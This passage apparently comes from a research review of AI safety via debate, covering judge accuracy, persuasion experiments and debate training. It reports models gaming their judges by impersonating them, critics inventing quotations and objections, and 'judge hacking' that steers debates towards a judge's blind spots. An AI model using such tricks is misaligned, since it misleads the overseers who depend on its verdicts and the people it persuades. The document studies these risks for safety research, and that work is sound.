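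The gain disappears when $a$ reaches $f/(f+s)$, which is between 69% and 77% for the three debate rows in the table. If the rates stayed the same, debate would stop helping judges who could already answer about three-quarters of the questions. The rates might change, since people who know a subject well may be harder to talk out of a right answer. Still, the judges in the two-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues were right 81% of the time without arguments and gained nothing from them.

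This is why beating consultancy is weaker evidence than beating direct answering. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, debate finished 10.1 points ahead of consultancy. The judges' improvement during debate accounts for 6.9 of those points. The other 3.2 arose because consultancy made judges slightly worse and the debate judges had started slightly ahead. Michael and colleagues also found a 10-point lead, but it can't be split up this way because their judges could not have answered well alone.

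Some of debate's lead over consultancy may come simply from the judge hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested this with a model as the judge. On easier questions, the judge was 82.2% accurate with two separate consultants, one for each answer, compared with 82.5% with debate and 73.5% with a single consultant. On harder questions, accuracy was 65.7% with debate and 62.0% with two consultants. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* separates these effects further by showing some judges only an answer and a critic's first response. The human experiments that compared debate with consultancy didn't include tests like these, so they can't show whether people benefit from the debaters' replies to each other or just from having two advisers.

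None of these experiments tests the equilibrium claim, because the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend. The experiments show how people judge the lies that debaters had to tell, but a debater who could choose which lie to tell might find a more convincing one.

### Is the truth easier to defend without an opponent?

If truth were persuasive enough on its own, a lone adviser should be more convincing when defending it. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), giving 123 psychology students tricky two-answer questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. In the key conversation, GPT-4.5 tried to talk each student out of an answer they had been unsure about.

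GPT-4.5 succeeded 76% of the time when it defended the right answer and 82% of the time when it defended the wrong one. The difference could be chance, but there was no sign of the advantage for truth that Jones and colleagues had predicted. The students were right 51% of the time before these conversations and 47% afterwards. Some of them had already had four conversations in which GPT-4.5 defended the wrong answer, and had learned the right answer after each one. It still succeeded with 61% of them in the fifth.

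Consultants had more success arguing for the truth in the study by Rahman and colleagues. They persuaded judges who were wrong to switch to the right answer 75% of the time, and judges who were right to switch to the wrong answer 51% of the time.

The judges' own knowledge may explain the different results. Jones and colleagues chose questions that their students were unsure about, and the conversations lasted little more than a minute on average. Across their four experiments, truth had an advantage only with people who were already very confident in their answer. The judges in the COVID-19 study had lived through the pandemic and spent about 11 minutes on each claim, so they could probably test what they heard against what they already knew.

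On this reading, an opponent matters most to judges who can't check anything for themselves, and those are the judges debate is meant for. But Jones and colleagues didn't run debates, so they can't show whether an opponent would have helped their students.

### When models do the judging

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like to use language models instead. Carro and colleagues tested eight models as judges of debates about the same topics, and most gained less than people did.

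The five commercial models already answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly before the debates. Only GPT-5.2 clearly improved. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o changed by three percentage points or less, and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse. The three smaller, openly available models also got worse, and the accuracy of one of them, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Kenton and colleagues had also found mixed results when no text was hidden from the model judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but can still follow them. They are tentative because people and models differ in many other ways, and because they didn't directly vary how much weaker the judge was.

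The researchers told some model judges to hold a false belief about the general topic and others to hold the true one. Debate then tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further in the direction it already leaned. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when it had the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it had the false one, although either change could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro with the false belief moved towards the truth, as people with false beliefs had, but its accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 20.2%.

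These results are hard to interpret, because a model that keeps its assigned view may just be staying in character. The models were instructed to answer from that point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants, and got a much better result. These judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters had information about their backgrounds, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o with no assigned background.

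Carro and colleagues also had panels of three or seven models discuss each debate before giving a final answer. Some panels were made up entirely of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with a narrow majority told to hold one belief and the rest told to hold the other. Judges in the minority switched sides more often when their assigned belief was true. In panels of three, minority judges with the true belief abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

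In the panels of three, the minority judges with the true belief gave in more often than those with the false one. They were slightly more confident, so lack of confidence doesn't explain the difference. Forcing agreement lowered accuracy in panels where most judges had the true belief, from 92.6% before the discussion to 81.9% after it.

Panels that mixed different models showed the opposite pattern. In mixed panels of seven, minority judges who held the true belief gave it up 11.1% of the time, and those who held the false belief switched to the true one 27.8% of the time. Mixed panels of three showed the same reversal, but it could be due to chance. Discussion also raised the accuracy of the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in mixed panels had different assigned backgrounds as well as different models, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

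Carro and colleagues give two possible explanations for the result among the copies of Claude. False views may have been more persuasive, or the copies may have held false beliefs more firmly than true ones, even though they received both in the same way. If the second is right, the result has more to do with how these models follow instructions than with how persuasive falsehoods are.

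## Can persuasive technique beat the better case?

In most of the experiments so far, the two debaters had the same skill and instructions, and differed only in the answer they defended. A sophist hopes to win with the weaker case by presenting it better. To measure how well that works, researchers must vary the presentation while keeping the facts the same.

### Detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used debates about four short detective stories. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the story had often thought that suspect guilty. Both debaters had the whole story, but the judge read only the debate. Each side described the scene, made its accusation and then gave a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret the facts of the story but couldn't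 invent new ones.

The researchers first produced a plain debate for each story. They then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal in a style meant to trigger a common error of judgment. One style relied on first impressions, another on length, another on faulty reasoning and another on technical-sounding language. Each style went to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in others. With two versions of each rewritten debate, this made

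$$4 \times (1 + 4 \times 2 \times 2) = 68$$

debates. Each of 369 people judged one of them, and earned a small bonus for picking the culprit.

On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would otherwise split evenly, a side using one of these styles could expect to win nearly 59% of the time. Estimates for individual styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points. None was statistically significant on its own, and there was no sign that any style worked better than the others.

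The styles helped the right side as often as the wrong one, so the shift doesn't mean that judges became less accurate overall. They were right only about half the time, with 63% accuracy when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order. However, each story had the same first speaker in all its debates, so the two stories where the real culprit's accuser went first may have been easier. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having both debaters write at the same time.

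Would 8.6 points be enough to cancel a truth advantage? Liu and colleagues used a statistical model in which a style changes the log-odds of winning by a fixed amount $\beta$:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{first speaker wins})}{P(\text{second speaker wins})} = \alpha + \beta X$$

Here $\alpha$ covers everything else that affects the verdict, and $X$ is 1 if the first speaker uses the style, −1 if the second speaker does and 0 if neither does. Their result implies a $\beta$ of roughly 0.35. Suppose that liars in the earlier experiments had gained the same amount from technique. In Carro and colleagues' pooled debates, the true side's win rate would have fallen from 58.6% to about 50%, eliminating its advantage. In Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates, it would have fallen from 70.1% to about 62%. The true side would still have won most of those debates, but the judges had been right 63.2% of the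 time before hearing any argument, so debate would no longer have helped them. The comparison is rough because the topics and debaters differed.

It is also hard to know whether 8.6 points is typical. Liu and colleagues tested every rewritten debate on six model judges and kept a rewrite only if its style won over at least one judge and put off none. Otherwise they rewrote it again. An ordinary attempt at rhetoric would probably have less effect, but a determined liar could combine several styles, tailor them to one judge or test them on people beforehand. The debaters in this study were following instructions, but models can also find tricks on their own. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model that argued without an opponent learned to add comments such as "The judge is convinced".

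The study's biggest limitation is that the researchers rewrote one side and left the other side's words unchanged, so the rebuttal still answered the plain version. If a debater used a fallacy, nobody pointed it out to the judge. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can sway judges even when the other side has a chance to respond, but their debates don't really test this.

Among judges of the rewritten debates, 30% correctly identified the side that had used a biased style. They sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the style may have protected them, so pointing it out to judges might have helped. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected its case.

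### Persuasion without an opponent

Persuasive technique should matter most when no opponent is there to rebut it. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each participant then talked with a model that argued for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false, so the model arguing against the theory was nearly always defending the truth.

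Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows how far the average rating moved in the direction the model argued for.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
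| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

Truth had no consistent advantage when the models were free to lie. The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. Among the newer models, Claude and Grok moved people further towards the theory than away from it, and Gemini did the opposite. GPT-5.2 was the exception. When the researchers told it to argue for the theory, it usually argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

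Averages hide the truth's advantage in producing large shifts in belief. With the first version of GPT-4o, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the position the model argued for, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for their theory. Falsehood tended to produce more small shifts. The truth's advantage might not help a judge who has to pick a side, because a small shift is enough to change the verdict of somebody who is undecided.

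Truth had a clearer advantage in what people were willing to say publicly. In the last of the four studies, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2. Hearing the case for the theory had much smaller effects. With Claude and Grok, the proportion who would share a supporting post rose by under nine points, which could be due to chance. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, having to defend their verdicts publicly might make judges harder to mislead.

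### Misleading people with true statements

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, and left it about as good at arguing against them. Part of the reduction came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model, despite its instructions, made no real attempt to defend the theory and often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. But even when the model defended the theory, it was 64% as effective as the standard version.

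It still misled some people, although only 5.9% of its claims were clearly false, down from 22.8% for the standard version. It did this mostly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A rule against false statements can therefore give truth an advantage without stopping a skilled liar. The detective debates had such a rule, and their judges were still right only about half the time.

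An opponent can explain why a true statement is misleading, while a fact-checker who looks at one sentence at a time may find nothing wrong with it.

### The advantage of saying more

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why falsehoods were so persuasive. The study compared AI models with several groups of people who tried to change others' opinions on British political issues in text conversations. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and earned bonuses for persuading people. The models still moved opinions 6.0 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did.

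The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters, who could practise against the model and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. The gap shrank to 4.1 points. It disappeared only when the researchers made the model write replies about as short and slow as the debaters' own. The model normally wrote 294 words in under a second, whereas the debaters had averaged 54 words in 95 seconds.

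Hackenburg and colleagues traced the difference to the amount of information. An unrestricted model made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and a restricted one about 12. Across the different groups of people and models, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, so false claims seem to have helped too. Listeners could barely detect them, as the share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought their partner had lied.

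These were opinions about policy, so the experiment couldn't measure a truth advantage. But it suggests why Costello and colleagues found such a small one. Listeners may respond to the number of apparent facts without being able to check them, and someone who makes facts up can offer at least as many as someone who doesn't. Persuasion doesn't depend on falsehood, though. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot persuaded people although 95.7% of its claims passed an accuracy check.

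Debate can remove much of this advantage by giving both sides the same word limit, such as the 100 words per turn that Carro and colleagues allowed. In the detective debates, the style with the largest estimated effect relied on length, so a strict limit would have ruled it out. Debate also protects judges by making it clear from the start that both sides are trying to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that a chatbot is less persuasive when people know it is trying to persuade them.

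Waiting before asking for a verdict would also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a developer training a model on verdicts will normally use the one the judge gives straight after the debate.

### What an opponent can correct

Costello and colleagues tested something similar to a rebuttal, though not in a debate. After the model had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. One participant had been 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model raised this to 99%, and the correction lowered it to 10%. In the first study, corrections reduced belief by an average of 19.2 points, leaving people more sceptical than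 at the start.

This is encouraging, but correcting a lie is harder for a debater. The researchers vouched for the correction, and the model that had lied couldn't reply. In a debate, each side can accuse the other of lying, and the judge has to work out which accusation is true.

An opponent can also copy the technique. If a liar gains by sounding technical, an honest debater can sound technical too. In the model that Liu and colleagues used, a style helps either side equally, so if both debaters used it, the effects would presumably cancel out and the stronger case would again decide the debate. But the honest debater would also have learned to manipulate the judge, which is what worried Irving and colleagues about training systems to be convincing.

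Copying works only when both sides can exploit the judge's error, and some errors favour a particular answer. If a judge distrusts complicated explanations and the true explanation is complicated, the liar benefits and the honest debater has nothing to copy. In the digit experiment, the judge was prone to mistake 4s for 9s, which helped only a liar who claimed to see a 9.

The honest debater can tell the judge about the error, but the judge has to decide whether to believe this and may make the same error again. An argument for why a complicated explanation is better here is itself complicated, so the judge may discount it for the same reason. Adding an opponent helps a judge who lacks information or has overlooked something, but it helps much less if the judge sees both arguments clearly and consistently weighs them wrongly.

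### Steering a debate towards the judge's mistakes

A judge who is usually right can still be easy to exploit. Voudouris, Witte and Akata call this exploitation "judge hacking". In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026), they consider debates that split a claim repeatedly until the judge can decide one small piece. Carro and colleagues describe the paper as showing that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win.

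The danger is that a debater has some control over which small piece the judge ends up deciding. Suppose a judge makes a mistake in the liar's favour on 2 claims in 100, and the liar could end the debate on any of $n$ different claims. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of those claims is a safe place for the liar to end up is

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

which is 87% when $n$ is 100. A test on randomly chosen claims would show that this judge is 98% accurate, but the liar would usually have a way to win. This assumes that the liar can find the mistake and that the opponent can't steer the debate elsewhere, so it is close to a worst case.

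Voudouris and colleagues argue that the worst case is what matters, so a judge should be reliable on every claim that a dishonest debater could reach. Experiments with assigned answers show only how judges do on average, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. One open problem that Buhl and colleagues list for their safety case is how to design debates that limit the damage from systematic human error.

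### Would a jury be harder to exploit?

Voudouris and colleagues think a diverse jury might help. The classic argument for juries, made by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, is that if each juror is right more often than not and their mistakes are independent, the majority vote of a large enough jury will almost always be right. *When consensus acquits* points out that the standard theory still assumes this kind of independence, but a shared bias breaks that assumption.

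Suppose each juror judges 80% of ordinary claims correctly, but all the jurors share a blind spot covering one claim in ten, where each is right only 30% of the time. Their mistakes are otherwise independent. The table shows how often a single juror or a majority of nine would be right.

| Kind of claim | One juror | Nine jurors who share the blind spot | Nine jurors, three with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
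| Ordinary | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| In the blind spot | 30% | 10% | 83% |

If all nine jurors share a blind spot, voting raises their average accuracy on random claims from 75% to 89%, but makes them less accurate than a single juror on claims in that blind spot, where a liar would try to end the debate. A developer who tested the jury on random claims could miss this weakness. Voting is safer than relying on one juror only if most of the jurors don't share the same blind spot.

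Juries made up of language models often do share their mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) describes juries made from copies of one small model. A single copy was right 46.3% of the time, three copies 47.5% and five copies 48.2%. Mixing models from different families didn't make their errors independent either, as long as they all received the same instructions. Another paper has the title *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026). By a standard formula, if the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ judges are worth about

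$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Nine judges are worth only two if $\rho$ is about 0.44. At that level of correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth fewer than three.

Models' shared mistakes can also favour one side. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of answers to mathematical and other questions. Among the three best judges, 60% to 65% of errors were acceptances of a wrong answer. That tendency would help a consultant defending a falsehood. In a debate it might partly cancel out, because the judge can't accept both answers.

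Jurors who talk before voting may lose some independence. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) had seven models judge whether code worked. When they voted without seeing each other's answers, the majority was right 82.2% of the time. Disagreement was a useful warning, since the majority was right in only 65.3% of the cases where a single vote could change the result, compared with 85.5% of the rest. After one round of discussion, most of that disagreement had gone. This fits Carro and colleagues' finding that people did better by voting than by discussing the debate.

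Agreement among judges is especially poor evidence if somebody has been looking for a way to fool them all. *When consensus acquits* discusses the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which according to tradition acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. One reason for such a rule is that unanimity can be a sign that something other than the evidence has influenced all the judges. Applied to debate, this reasoning would mean re-examining close votes without taking unanimous ones as proof.

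Another proposal is to give more weight to confident jurors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wants researchers to test whether this would improve training, and Carro and colleagues got their most accurate human verdicts this way. But persuasion can raise confidence without raising accuracy, as it did in their consultancies, so a skilled liar could cause the jurors who were most completely fooled to have the most influence.

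Voudouris and colleagues also ask whether juries should mix people and models. Carro and colleagues tried a small version, in which one person and two models discussed a debate. People's accuracy rose from 54.3% after the debate to 57.1% after the discussion, a gain that could easily be chance. The models were told to defend opposite answers, so the discussion was more like a second debate than a jury of people and models with different blind spots.

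Liu and colleagues suggest improving judges' decisions by having them first assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections, as some legal scholars have recommended for courts. In their study, people who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who focused on things like motive. Telling everyone to look at physical evidence might not produce the same gain, because the people who did so unprompted may have been better judges to begin with. It would also be an odd rule for debates that aren't about crimes. A more general checklist could apply to more debates, but a debater who knew what was on it could prepare for it.

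## Does the advantage last when debaters are trained to win?

Training is an efficient way for a debater to find mistakes by the judge that it can exploit. When a model is rewarded for winning a judge's verdict, it becomes more likely to repeat whatever won, whether that was a sound proof or a trick. Most of the debaters in the earlier experiments were only following instructions, whereas a trained debater can find by chance a trick that nobody thought of and then use it in every debate.

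Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, so testing debaters that have been trained to win comes closest to their proposal. For years there was little evidence from such tests. Kenton and colleagues used untrained debaters in 2024, and found that weak model judges gained little over answering alone unless the debaters could read a text that the judges couldn't. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, from the same year, trained debaters by having a model argue against itself about stories that the judge couldn't read. The researchers also trained the judge to give realistic probabilities. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, explains that the model judge in an earlier study had believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. With the new judge, accuracy still rose as the debaters became more skilled, and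 debate was the only arrangement where this clearly happened. But the researchers assigned the answers, half of them wrong, so they couldn't find out which answers a model would choose to defend in order to win.

### Learning mathematics from a weaker judge

In August 2026, a team at Google DeepMind that included Kenton published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which reports an experiment in which the model did choose. RLAIF stands for "reinforcement learning from AI feedback", where a model scores the answers instead of a person. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring.

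In each debate, Alice wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem, Bob criticised it, and a judge decided whether her final answer was right. One model, of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, played both Alice and Bob. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout training and could solve about 67% of the problems itself. Alice's success rate started slightly below that and soon exceeded it. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each debate. Alice's score was the share $r$ that accepted her answer, and Bob's was $1-r$.

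Alice can therefore give whichever answer she expects to win with, as in the equilibrium claim. But Bob gains only when the judge rejects her answer, so he has to argue for something false whenever she is right.

The researchers compared this with training Alice by herself, either on the judge's verdicts or on the answer key. They used the key to measure accuracy in every run, but trained Alice on it only in the last setup.

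When Alice trained alone on the judge's verdicts, her score kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She had learned to add comments in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained something like this when training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Her tricks seemed to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did, perhaps because a judge has much the same weaknesses whatever the problem.

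With Bob as critic, her accuracy rose more slowly but stayed near its peak. The peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when she trained alone and 77.3% when she trained on the answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the difference:

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45$$

The gain of two percentage points is small, and it comes from four runs with Bob, three without him, and a single run on the answer key. The researchers acknowledge that their statistics make it look more certain than it is, because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. The lack of a later decline matters more in practice, because a developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked and would probably train a lone Alice for too long.

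### How to tell that a judge is failing

Judge accuracy can hide this kind of failure. If 75 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that accepts 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones is 85% accurate. If it later accepts all 75 right ones and 23 of the wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 77%, even though it now accepts nearly every solution.

The DeepMind team used a measure called the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and around 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. It builds on how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones:

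$$\Delta = P(\text{judge accepts} \mid \text{right}) - P(\text{judge accepts} \mid \text{wrong})$$

If a share $p$ of the answers are right and the judge accepts a share $a$ of all answers, then

$$\text{MCC} = \Delta \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{a(1-a)}}$$

In the example, the MCC falls from about 0.58 to 0.25. In the experiment, it declined steadily when Alice trained alone but took much longer to fall when Bob was there.

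This is good evidence that an opponent can protect a judge during training. It also helps explain why Carro and colleagues' model judges mostly gained nothing from debate. Those judges assessed debates between models that hadn't trained against them, whereas Bob's main benefit came later in training, when the judge would otherwise have become worse. Carro and colleagues still see their results as a warning against fully automated training, because a judge that can't follow a debate would give a poor training signal from the start.

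### When the critic wins too easily

Alice has a reason to be right only if right answers win more often than wrong ones, so $\Delta$ also roughly measures her incentive. Without Bob, Alice shrinks $\Delta$ by getting her wrong answers accepted. Bob can also shrink it, by getting her right answers rejected, and at first he did. With no limit on length, his critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge was biased towards long text. According to the team's blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Alice's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers think that debate training will lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

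To fix this, they penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. All three limits worked, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. But a short critique may leave Bob no room to explain a subtle mistake.

This weakens the case for a natural truth advantage. Without a limit, Bob won even when Alice was right. He also had the advantage of reading her solution before he wrote anything, while she had to prepare for any objection he might make. The correct side did better only after the researchers found the judge's weakness and changed the rules to guard against it.

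Even with a limit, Bob was not reliably honest. He often pointed out steps that Alice really had skipped, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The researchers had told him to confirm correct solutions, which he often did early in training but rarely by the end, because he lost points for agreeing with Alice.

The researchers don't mind this much in principle, because they use only Alice's first answer after training and discard Bob. They compare him to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case for a client, guilty or not. This is fair as long as his false objections fail more often than his true ones. But training one side of a debate to be right can involve training the other to mislead, and in this experiment the same model played both sides.

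The researchers also tested how hard it is to persuade this judge of the truth. They trained Bob separately, with the answer key, in two ways. He learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. Being able to recognise the truth wasn't enough to make him good at defending it. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts were either too inconsistent for Bob to learn from or too hard to change.

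The rules may have made this harder, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a solution with a faulty step can still end with the right number. So even if Bob showed that a step was wrong, the judge might have to work out the answer itself. In Irving and colleagues' version, by contrast, exposing one flaw is enough to win.

### Weaker judges and dishonest instructions

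To test a much weaker judge, the DeepMind team turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. When Alice argued alone, she fooled this judge sooner. Adding Bob helped, and letting Alice reply to him helped more. When she could reply, she was nearly as accurate as in the shorter debates with the stronger judge.

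In these debates, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and wrongly claimed that she had misread the question, and she replied with accusations in capital letters. Even so, the longer exchange seemed to make the judge pay more attention to the mathematics. Software could have caught the invented quotations, as it did in the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, but the false claims about misreading would be harder to check automatically.

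In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and sometimes revealed this with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end of training she was ignoring the instruction and solving the problems about as well as before, because correct answers won more often. The same thing happened when she trained without Bob, so the change came more from the reward than from debate. The researchers call this a fairly mild test. A model that had learned to mislead during earlier training might be harder to change.

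### When does a critic help at all?

A critic can help only if it knows something the judge doesn't and the judge uses it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, studied this without training any models. It tested whether debate would give a developer more accurate scores to train on. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, another copy of it acted as the critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model defended its answer without a critic.

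The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone and how much the critic improved the judge's macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to identifying right answers and identifying wrong ones.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
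| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

Having a debater who is better at solving problems isn't enough to make debate help. The second pair had a larger gap in solving ability than the first, but only the first benefited from debate. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked much less of the argument once a critic had spoken, tending to summarise the disagreement instead.

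Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the study can't show whether one would have been enough. Five pairs is also a small number to base a rule on. But it could be useful because a developer could check both conditions on a sample of problems before spending money on training.

In the pairs where debate helped, it mainly led judges to accept fewer wrong answers. The share they accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. For training, accepting fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer right ones, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first response, and further replies made no measurable difference.

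### Does the critic have to be trained too?

The research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to predict the effects of training. For each question, it had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, and had a weaker model judge the results. It then calculated how accurate the model would be if it always submitted whichever of $n$ randomly chosen solutions did best with the judge. The chance of submitting the judge's favourite of the 50 is

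$$1 - \left(\frac{49}{50}\right)^n$$

which rises from 2% when $n$ is 1 to 33% when $n$ is 20. Increasing $n$ therefore favours whatever the judge likes, roughly as training would.

With no critic, this selection made solutions to programming questions more popular with the judge but less accurate. On logic puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic reduced the harm on programming questions and formal mathematical proofs, but choosing the most damaging critiques made no clear further difference.

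This fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on a critic who tries as hard as possible to win. It also seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiment. In preliminary runs, using a critic that hadn't trained alongside Alice worked no better than using no critic, and the researchers concluded that Bob's training was essential.

The amount of pressure on the solver probably explains part of the difference. Selection can only pick from solutions the model has already written, so it won't find a trick that appears once in a million attempts. Training can make a rare trick gradually more common, and over thousands of steps Alice might find one that works against any critic who never changes. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a better critic might start to matter once the solver has learned to beat an ordinary one. Its main comparison used only 28 questions, and its estimates were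 too noisy to rule out a small benefit.

Its critics were also handicapped by being unable to think privately before writing. They often listed several supposed mistakes and took them back before finding a real one, and by then the judge had good reason to doubt them.

### Why similar experiments came out differently

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also discusses a concurrent experiment by another team, with a similar design but a less encouraging result. Training also made the model's solutions more accurate in that experiment, but the critic learned to attack every solution harshly, whether or not it contained a mistake. In longer debates, the critic first agreed with the solution, then denounced it in the final turn, when nobody could reply. The judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions.

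The solutions could keep improving because training still rewards a solver for being right as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, being right triples the solver's chance of winning, even though the judge rejects most right answers. So training can make answers more accurate without making the judge reliable.

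The DeepMind researchers point to the difficulty of the problems. The other team's model could already solve most of its problems, and the team limited the model's reasoning, apparently to leave room for improvement. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real mistakes to find, so it may score mainly by inventing them. The judge was also weaker, and the same habits developed more slowly when the team used a stronger one. The team's critics could also write several hundred words at a time, well beyond Bob's limits.

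All of these differences make the critic's false objections easier to make or harder to resist, so it isn't surprising that those objections became more of a problem. But the two experiments differed in all these ways at once, and nobody has varied them one at a time. On the current evidence, debate training can improve answers, but whether the judge remains reliable depends heavily on the details of the setup.

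### How much harm can a few wrong verdicts do?

The theorems about debate mostly describe players who already know how the judge decides. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) asks how debaters could learn this from verdicts alone. In its model, debaters propose an answer to each of a series of questions and argue about it. They hear the verdict but never find out whether the answer was right.

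Suppose the correct answer is the same for every question, either always yes or always no, and the debaters have to work out which. Each debater has two possible arguments, so there are four possible exchanges per question. One of the four leads the judge to the wrong verdict, and the debaters can't tell which one. Any exchange they choose has a 3 in 4 chance of producing the right verdict, so they will soon notice which answer wins more often. Lechner and colleagues proved that the debaters can average fewer than nine mistakes in total, however many questions there are.

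Now suppose the judge also gives the wrong verdict on a third of the questions, whatever the debaters say. The chance of a wrong verdict becomes

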